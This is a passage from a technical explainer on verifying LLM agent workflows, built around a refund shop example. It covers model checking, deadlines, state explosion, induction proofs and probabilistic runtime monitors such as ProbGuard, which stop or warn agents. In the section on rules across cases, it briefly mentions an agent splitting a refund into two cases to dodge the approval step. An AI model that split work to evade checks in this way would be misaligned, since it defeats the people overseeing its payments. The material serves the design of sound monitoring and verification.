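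A checker can cover all amounts at once by storing a formula about the fields instead of their values. After both checks are complete, for instance, the formula is *amount* > 0 and *approver* = *none*. The original net allows direct payment at this point. Adding the violation condition, *amount* > 500, gives a formula with solutions, such as 640 euros, so R5 fails. If the designer allows direct payment only when *amount* ≤ 500, the combined formula has no solution. If the designer also requires that the approver differ from the assessor, R5 holds for every amount and every employee.

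This search ends because the workflow only compares fields with one another and with a few constants. Such comparisons produce finitely many formulas that differ in meaning, so the checker eventually finds no new ones. Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic*, showed that this restriction and several others make verification decidable:

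| Restriction | A designer can write | A designer can't write |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons only | amount ≤ 500; approver ≠ assessor | total = price + shipping |
| minimum gaps between whole numbers | each new offer is at least €10 above the last | each new offer is at most €10 above the last |
| bounded lookback: values depend on a limited number of earlier steps | the sum of two items in an order | a running total over any number of payments |

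A fourth restriction, feedback freedom, is a special case of bounded lookback. Whichever restriction is used, the rule being checked must satisfy it too. For example, with minimum gaps, the method can check that $x$ is always at least $y$, but not that $x$ is always at least $y + 2$, because the negation would need a maximum gap.

Different parts of a process may satisfy different restrictions. In the paper's auction example, no single restriction covers the timer, the bids and the final fee together. The method splits the auction into parts that each satisfy one restriction, then verifies that any item sold before the timer runs out sells for more than the threshold price. The prototype, ada, tests for these restrictions and splits processes automatically, but its models have a fixed set of fields and no database.

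In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories*, Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) guaranteed that the search ends for several similar classes of formulas. They added a test that abandons a branch when the same obligations return and the history allows no new values. The test is safe for every formula, so the person writing the formula doesn't have to identify its class first. The search is certain to end if, for example, the formula never compares values at different steps, as in G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2), or if its only temporal operators are "next" and "eventually".

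A shop with a database must instead limit how much data it holds at once. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues call a process state-bounded if its database never holds more than some fixed number of values at once. New case numbers can keep arriving forever, as long as old ones leave. For example, the shop could allow at most 200 open cases and move each closed case to an archive that the process never reads.

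The bound helps because rules in this framework can only test whether values are the same or different. Renaming case 5,001 to 17 doesn't affect whether any rule holds, so the checker can reuse an archived case's number for a new one. This leaves finitely many structurally different databases to check. Because the method can't compare amounts by size, R5's threshold has to be a stored label such as "large". The rules can also track a value only while it stays in the database. R5 needs the assessor's name only until the payment, but "never refund a customer whose claim we once rejected" fails this condition if the customer's record is removed with the case. If rules can refer to values after they have been removed, verification is undecidable even with a state bound.

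Whether a process is state-bounded is undecidable in general. Designers can instead use a stricter condition, which software can check quickly using a graph of how data moves. Under this condition, a loop that keeps requesting new values cannot feed a loop that keeps copying them forward. A chat history that stores every message for as long as the account exists would fail this check.

*VERIFAS* (Li, Deutsch and Vianu, 2017) describes a verifier designed to be practical for processes whose tables can grow without limit. Its main example keeps a pool of all orders and repeatedly takes one out to check the customer's credit, restock an item or ship it. The verifier checked temporal properties of real and synthetic workflows within seconds and was more than ten times faster than the team's earlier tool, which was built on the general model checker Spin.

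In exchange, the designer gives up arithmetic and arranges the work as a hierarchy of tasks. References between tables also can't form a cycle. An order can point to a customer and the customer to a credit record, but an employee table can't have a column that points to each employee's supervisor in the same table. The shop could therefore verify that the assessor and approver are different people, but it would need another way to model the rule that the approver must be the assessor's supervisor.

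*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) presents a method that combines databases with arithmetic and supports all LTLf operators. The paper proves that verification is decidable for systems with bounded lookback.

### Deadlines

The fourteen-day version of R2 needs a measure of time. Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time limits to the temporal operators:

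$$\mathsf{G}\big(receive \to \mathsf{F}_{\le 14\ days}\,(pay \vee reject)\big)$$

Ordinary LTLf can only count steps, for example by nesting "next" to require a decision within five events. For an LLM agent the two can differ enormously:

| Case | Events from request to decision | Time | Within 5 events | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent waits for a busy manager | 4 | 20 days | yes | no |
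| the agent asks the customer many questions | 30 | 6 minutes | no | yes |

A step limit can stop an agent that repeats itself, but checking a customer's deadline requires timestamps. On a finished trace, the check takes one subtraction per request.

During a run, the monitor also needs a signal from a clock. If it checks the rules only when a new event arrives, it never raises an alarm when the deadline passes on a forgotten case. The shop can schedule a "deadline reached" event when the request arrives and cancel it when the agent pays or rejects the claim.

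Before deployment, the model can include time as another number field. In the auction modelled by Felli and colleagues, a timer starts at a number of days and an action reduces it until it expires. Their restrictions cover models with one clock but not, in general, models with several. If the shop gives the manager two days to answer within the fourteen days for the whole case, the model needs two clocks. Timed automata, a standard model for systems with several clocks, suit this better. The method for verifying them groups clock readings that behave alike into finitely many regions.

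### Rules across cases

Suppose the shop refunds at most 1,000 euros per customer per day without a special review. A customer opens three cases on the same day:

| Case | Payment | R5 | Customer's total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | €450 | holds | €450 |
| 202 | €450 | holds | €900 |
| 203 | €450 | holds | €1,350 |

The third payment breaks the limit, but separate monitors for each case do not detect the violation. Process monitoring usually works this way. De Giacomo and colleagues define it as checking whether a single running process instance satisfies its constraints. Separate monitors also miss a refund of 640 euros that an agent splits into two cases of 320 euros to avoid the approval. Similarly, Ann and Ben can approve each other's assessments all year without breaking R5.

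Treating all of a customer's requests as one case would catch violations of the daily limit but interfere with checking R1 to R3, as in the account that stayed open for fifteen years. The shop should instead send each payment to two monitors, one for the request and one for the customer's payments that day. The second monitor has to add up amounts, which quantifiers alone can't do for an unlimited number of payments. It can keep a running total for each customer and delete it at midnight.

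If two agents handle the customer's cases at the same time, checking the total and updating it must be a single operation. Otherwise both agents may read a total of 700 euros and each pay 250, bringing the customer's total to 1,200.

Running totals fit none of the three restrictions in the table above, and VERIFAS has no arithmetic to add the amounts in its pool of orders. The shop can still prove its limit by induction, the method Moon and Varshney used for software around an agent. The total starts at 0, and the payment tool refuses any payment $m$ that would bring it above 1,000. So if the total is at most 1,000 before a call, it is at most 1,000 afterwards. The proof holds for any number of cases and agents, as long as every refund goes through that tool.

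## Why the checks stop scaling

If a workflow's data stay within fixed limits, its model has finitely many states, so a model checker will finish if it has enough time and memory. The earlier checks needed little of either because the refund net has only eight markings and R1's automaton has only three states. Other checks can run out because parallel steps can make a model enormous, and some short formulas have enormous automata.

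### Parallel steps multiply states

Suppose the shop also uses agents to vet new suppliers. Six agents work in parallel on tax, bank details, insurance, sanctions, contract and delivery terms. Each takes three steps: request a document, check it and file it. At any moment an agent has completed between zero and three steps, so the model has $4^6 = 4{,}096$ states. The 18 steps can happen in far more orders than that:

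$$\frac{18!}{(3!)^6} = 137{,}225{,}088{,}000$$

A program that tested a million orders per second would need 38 hours. A model checker is much faster because many orders lead to the same state, and it explores what can follow from that state only once. With enough agents, even the number of states becomes too large:

| Parallel agents | States | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 137 billion |
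| 10 | about 1 million | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 2 × 10⁶⁶ |

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Data can cause it too, since each yes/no field that changes independently doubles the number of states. Steps in sequence only add to the total, so a plan of 500 sequential steps has 501 states.

### Short formulas with large automata

In LTLf, the rule "the third event from the end is an approval" is written F(approve ∧ X X *Last*). Because the case could end after any event, the state of a monitor's automaton must always record which of the latest three events were approvals. That takes $2^3 = 8$ states, and the same rule for the $n$-th event from the end takes $2^n$.

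No two of these states can be merged. If two histories differ at one of the latest $n$ events, adding the same few events to both moves the difference to the $n$-th place from the end, where the rule holds for one history and fails for the other. For $n = 20$, the automaton needs 1,048,576 states, although the formula has only about 20 operators.

This applies to deterministic automata, which have exactly one next state for each event. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which approval will turn out to be the right one, so it needs only $n + 1$ states. Translating an LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause exponential growth, and making that automaton deterministic can cause it again, so in the worst case the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For formulas that use only past operators, the worst case is singly exponential.

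Few shops need a rule about the twentieth event from the end, but ordinary Declare rules can also produce a very large automaton when combined. Suppose the shop has 30 response rules, each with its own two activities. Each rule's automaton has two states, "nothing outstanding" and "something outstanding". A single automaton for all 30 rules has $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion, because any combination of the 30 responses can be outstanding.

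Thirty separate monitors need only 60 states in total, but they can't detect conflicts between rules early. Response rules with no activities in common can't conflict, so the shop can build joint automata only for the groups of rules that share activities.

A monitor also doesn't have to build the whole automaton in advance. For the rule about the twentieth event, it can keep a list of the latest 20 events. It is harder to check whether a rule is satisfiable or to compute a strategy, because the software may have to consider states that no actual case reaches.

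### Worst-case bounds

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

| Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| LTL model checking | PSPACE-complete; time linear in the number of states, exponential in the formula |
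| CTL model checking on a graph of states | time proportional to the graph size times the formula length |
| CTL model checking on a list of parallel components | PSPACE-complete for a fixed formula |
| LTLf satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| LTLf synthesis | doubly exponential time |
| classical and structural soundness of workflow nets | EXPSPACE-complete |
| generalised soundness of workflow nets | PSPACE-complete |

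The two rows for CTL can describe the same check. The supplier process has six components with four states each, 24 states in all, but the combined graph has 4,096, one for each combination of component states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the step from one agent to several as a change of complexity class. The class changes because the input is measured as a list of agents instead of a finished graph, so this is another way to describe state explosion.

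*The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) compares how hard it is to check three versions of soundness. Classical soundness, the version used for the refund net, starts with one token. The other two start with $k$ tokens, one for each request the shop puts into the net, and require that these can always become $k$ tokens at the end. Structural soundness requires this for at least one $k$, and generalised soundness requires it for every $k$. Generalised soundness is the easiest of the three to check, even though it covers every $k$.

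Cancellation can make soundness impossible to check in general. When a customer withdraws a request, a cancel step may have to remove all tokens from part of the net, however many there are. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) completed the proof that all three kinds of soundness are undecidable for nets with such steps. Four of these steps are enough to make generalised soundness undecidable, and the paper conjectures that it is still decidable with only one. An ordinary cancel button doesn't cause this problem if no place can ever hold more than one token, because the net then has finitely many markings and a search will finish.

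A worst-case bound means that no algorithm can be fast on every input, but it doesn't predict the time for a typical one. Soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, yet each of the 735 industrial process models in the study took milliseconds to check, because real processes rarely resemble the nets that theorists construct to prove such bounds. A low bound doesn't guarantee a fast check either. CTL model checking takes time linear in the number of states, but 20 parallel agents produce a trillion states. A team can learn more by timing the check on its own model with two, four and six agents to see how quickly the time grows.

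### Searching less

Several methods reduce the search. These are the results for the six supplier agents, assuming they don't affect each other and the rule doesn't concern the order of their steps:

| Method | What the checker handles | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| listing all states | 4,096 states | – |
| symbolic search | a short formula for all the states | predictable memory use |
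| partial-order reduction | 19 states along one order | some rules about order |
| bounded checking | runs of up to 18 steps | proof for longer runs |
| splitting into parts | six models with 4 states each | time spent finding the right assumptions |

Symbolic search stores a set of states as a formula. "Every agent has completed between zero and three steps" describes all 4,096 states at once, and the formula would be hardly longer for 20 agents. Tools often store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes/no questions. Around 1990, researchers used them to check hardware designs with more than 10²⁰ states. But the size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions, and some relations, such as multiplication, produce enormous diagrams in every order, so it is hard to know in advance whether a particular workflow's diagram will fit in memory.

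Partial-order reduction tries only one order for steps that are independent, meaning that either order leads to the same state and neither step prevents the other. If the tax agent and the bank agent both update the supplier's risk score, their steps may not be independent, in which case the checker has to try both orders. It must also try both if a rule depends on the order, such as "check sanctions before bank details". Rules with "next", such as Declare's chain response, usually don't work with this method, because skipping an order also changes which event directly follows which.

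Bounded checking uses a solver to search for a run of up to $k$ steps that breaks the rule. Every run of the supplier process has at most 18 steps, so $k = 18$ gives a complete proof. If an agent can keep asking for documents, runs have no maximum length, and a violation may occur just beyond the bound. For a safety property, a bound equal to the number of states is always enough, since the shortest path to a violation never visits the same state twice, but this bound is too large to be of much use when there are a trillion states.

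Checking a system part by part requires a guarantee about how each part behaves. Suppose the identity agent guarantees that it reports "confirmed" only after a successful check. The payment agent may assume this and guarantees that it pays only after receiving that report. A checker can test each guarantee separately, and together they imply R1. This can fail if the guarantees are circular. If the identity agent guarantees to confirm the customer once the payment agent has reserved the money, and the payment agent guarantees to reserve the money once the customer is confirmed, they can both wait forever without violating either guarantee.

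*Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends such contracts between the segments of a long plan and between agents. It also suggests starting with a coarse model and adding detail only when necessary. For the refund agent, the coarse model could combine lookups of orders, policies and shipping records into one "read" step. If the checker then reports a violation that the real process can't produce, the software separates the steps involved and runs the check again. This saves a lot of work if few details matter to the rule. Otherwise the model may grow back to nearly its original size.

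### Any number of agents

Some systems start a new agent whenever the queue grows, so nobody knows in advance how many will be running. A check with three agents doesn't show what 300 can do. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every design that allows any number of components, whether a rule holds at all sizes.

The problem is easier if the agents are identical and never refer to one another by name. The checker then needs to track only how many agents are in each state. For 100 agents with four states each, this reduces about 10⁶⁰ combinations of states to 176,851 combinations of counts. A Petri net can represent an unlimited number of agents as tokens, and an algorithm can decide whether two tokens can ever be in the place "paying this refund" at once, in which case the customer may get the money twice.

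This method doesn't allow every kind of step. For example, the shop might want an agent to close the queue when no other agent is working. That step requires testing whether the number of other working agents is zero, which Petri nets can't do. Adding such tests can make the problem undecidable again, because they can let a net simulate a two-counter machine.

For a few designs, such as agents that pass a single permission around a ring, researchers have proved that checking a small number of agents is enough to cover any larger number. Without such a proof, the shop can enforce the rule in the shared payment tool, which is how the induction proof for the daily refund limit covered any number of agents.

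Existing work on LLM agents has barely tested these methods. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, neither of the two multi-agent verification studies it includes treats the agents as separate programs running at the same time. One combines a team of robots into a single automaton, and the other, *AgentVerify*, places the language model inside a single finite-state machine.

### Plans of more than 30 actions

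*Toward Safe LLM Agents* estimates that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. It says exhaustive model checking cannot handle coding tasks with more than 100 actions or research assistants that take more than 500. The range of 5 to 30 seems to reflect the tasks researchers used to test their systems, rather than the length at which the checks stop working.

The survey gives two reasons for the limit: the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and a language model can choose from about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) at each step. But a checker for R1 doesn't need to distinguish all those texts. If the refund agent can call any of six tools at each of 30 steps, there are about 2 × 10²³ possible histories, yet the checker needs only the latest event and the state of R1's automaton. With seven activities, that gives at most 21 combinations, regardless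 of the number of steps.

Several systems already go beyond the survey's range:

- Xavier and colleagues checked the structure of graphs with 5,000 steps in under a second, and a graph with a loop covers runs of any length.
- AgentLTL enforced rules on tasks that needed up to 50 tool calls.
- Moon and Varshney's proof covers any number of actions, because it concerns the software that executes them.

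Each of these relies on something that stays fixed, such as a graph, a set of rules or the surrounding software. The estimate is more reasonable for plans that an agent makes during the run. There is no plan to check beforehand, and a model in which any tool can follow any other will violate most useful rules.

The survey suggests verifying only the risky segments of a long plan, such as a payment or a deletion. This can work if the software carries the automaton's state from one segment to the next. To check a payment at step 490, it needs only R1's state at the start of that segment ("waiting" or "safe"), not the other 489 actions. By contrast, one robot-plan checker in the survey uses a language model with a sliding window, which worked best at five actions. In a refund, an authentication six actions before the payment would fall outside such a window.

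### Proofs that don't list states

A proof by induction can cover any number of states. Suppose the payment software records each authentication and requires that record for approvals and direct payments. Once a manager has approved a refund, the software pays it without checking the record again. We want to prove that if the shop has paid, it has authenticated the customer.

This statement is true at the start, so we check whether every activity preserves it. The payment after approval does not. If a case has an approval but no authentication, the statement holds because nobody has paid yet, but the next payment would break it. No real case can reach that state, but an induction proof must consider every state in which the statement holds. We therefore prove a stronger statement: "if the shop has approved or paid, it has authenticated the customer." Every activity preserves this, so R1 holds.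 The proof takes one small argument per activity, however many states the software has.

Finding the stronger statement is usually the hard part, and for large programs it used to take experts years. AI systems can now do much of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000. Some of the bugs Claude found had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

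People can trust such a proof without reading 600,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, verified program rejects every invalid proof. If the model hallucinates, it has to try again. In the Anthropic project, the checker was Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

A proof covers only the code and conditions in its theorem. The blog kirancodes describes an experiment in which Claude attacked a compression library verified in Lean by running it about 106 million times with varied inputs. Claude found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs, which the library's proof didn't cover.

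The Anthropic proofs are strong evidence that AI can verify large amounts of sequential code, but weaker evidence about teams of agents. They cover only single-threaded programs, which don't have the parallel steps that caused 137 billion possible orderings of steps in the supplier process. The method can handle parallel steps, and researchers have used it for operating systems that run several tasks at once.

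Someone also has to state what the software should do before an AI can prove that it does it. Metz's *Cyber Defence* gives this as one reason verifying software is harder than proving theorems in mathematics, where the rules have long been settled. The specification "doesn't crash" is easy to reuse across 123 libraries. A refund policy needs its own specification, though R1 is short enough that writing it down is a small part of the work.

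*Lean4Agent* (Wang et al.), which also uses proofs instead of a state search, argues that temporal logic can't express rules that depend on data. This is true of plain LTL, but first-order temporal logic expressed R5, which depends on data.

A proof about the payment software can guarantee R1 for any agent, but not R2, which requires the agent to act. For rules like R2, the shop may have to accept an estimate of how likely the agent is to comply.

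### Probabilities from past runs

A Markov chain is a graph of states in which each arrow has a probability. Suppose the shop's log contains 200 occasions when both checks were complete. The agent paid 100 times, rejected the claim 20 times, asked for more documents 60 times, and escalated the case 20 times to the queue that nobody empties. After the agent asks for documents, the case returns to the same state.

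Let $x$ be the probability that the customer eventually gets a decision. The agent decides immediately with probability 0.6. With probability 0.3 it asks for documents, and the chance of a decision is then $x$ again:

$$x = 0.6 + 0.3x, \qquad x = \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86$$

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express requirements about such numbers. It replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with a probability:

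$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.95}\,[\,\mathsf{F}(pay \vee reject)\,]$$

This formula is false here because 0.86 is below 0.95. CTL can show only that a decision is possible but not certain, which would also be true if its probability were 0.01 or 0.999. If the shop removes the *escalate* step and the agent sometimes pays or rejects, the probability of a decision becomes 1. The graph still contains an endless series of document requests, but its probability is zero.

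*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to warn about violations before they happen. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in past runs, then adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition so that a transition missing from the log doesn't get a probability of zero.

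During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold, the system either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
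| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented most unsafe behaviour, but at least 86% of tasks ended with neither a violation nor a result. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but this is the share of the original completions that remained.

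The ProbGuard paper also reports tests on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It highlights warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. The longer warnings have little practical value because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold without false alarms, the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. In three of them it was less than a second, too little for a human supervisor to react.

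The probabilities are also less certain than they look, because ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs. For the driving scenarios, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that it would take 185 to 1,016 runs to estimate the risk of a violation to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee. An error of 10 points would still be far too large for a shop that wants to keep its violation rate below 0.1%.

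A Markov chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, but an LLM agent's next step depends on the whole conversation. If the agent has already asked for a better receipt three times, it may be much more likely to escalate than it was at first, even though the chain treats both moments as the same state, "both checks complete". The shop can add the number of requests to the state, but every added fact multiplies the number of states. This is the same growth that exhausts a model checker's memory, and it can also leave too few past runs to estimate the probabilities for each state.

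Deadlines also add computation. For a ten-second limit in the driving tests, the monitor counts down 100 steps, which requires an automaton with 103 states. The software then combines this automaton with the Markov chain. For the household tasks, the researchers reduced the delay by calculating all probabilities in advance. Each lookup then took under 50 milliseconds, but the largest chain they timed had only 32 states, the number of possible combinations of five yes/no facts.

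### Counting violations in a sample

For the simplest estimate, which needs no model, the shop runs the agent on many test cases and counts the violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$, this chance falls below 5% at $n = 2{,}995$, so about 3,000 runs without a violation support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If one violation occurs, the shop needs about 4,700 runs in total for the same conclusion.

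The required number of runs depends on how rare the violation is but not on how many states the system has, so sampling works even when there are too many states to search. To support a claim that the violation rate is below one in a million, the shop needs about three million runs without a violation.

The result holds only for the conditions the shop sampled. Testing with 3,000 polite customers puts no bound on what happens when someone tries to deceive the agent. Running the same 30 conversations 100 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent samples of customer behavior. The shop must also start again whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because the old runs tested a different agent.

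Long runs need much lower rates per step. If each step has a 0.1% risk of a violation and the steps are independent, the risk over 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of violating a rule, the chance of at least one violation is 18% over 200 steps and 39% over 500. Steps in a real conversation are rarely independent, because an agent that misunderstands the policy at step 10 will probably still misunderstand it at step 11. Violations then cluster in a few bad runs, and the share of 200-step runs with at least one can be much lower than 18%. It can't exceed 20% (200 × 0.1%) if each step's overall risk is 0.1%.

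If steps are independent, keeping the risk of a violation in a 200-step run below 1% requires a risk of about 0.005% per step. Showing by sampling that an agent meets this limit takes roughly 60,000 steps without a violation, or about 300 complete runs. The shop can avoid this calculation for R1 by having the payment tool refuse every unauthenticated call, because the risk of an unauthenticated payment through that tool then doesn't grow with the number of steps.
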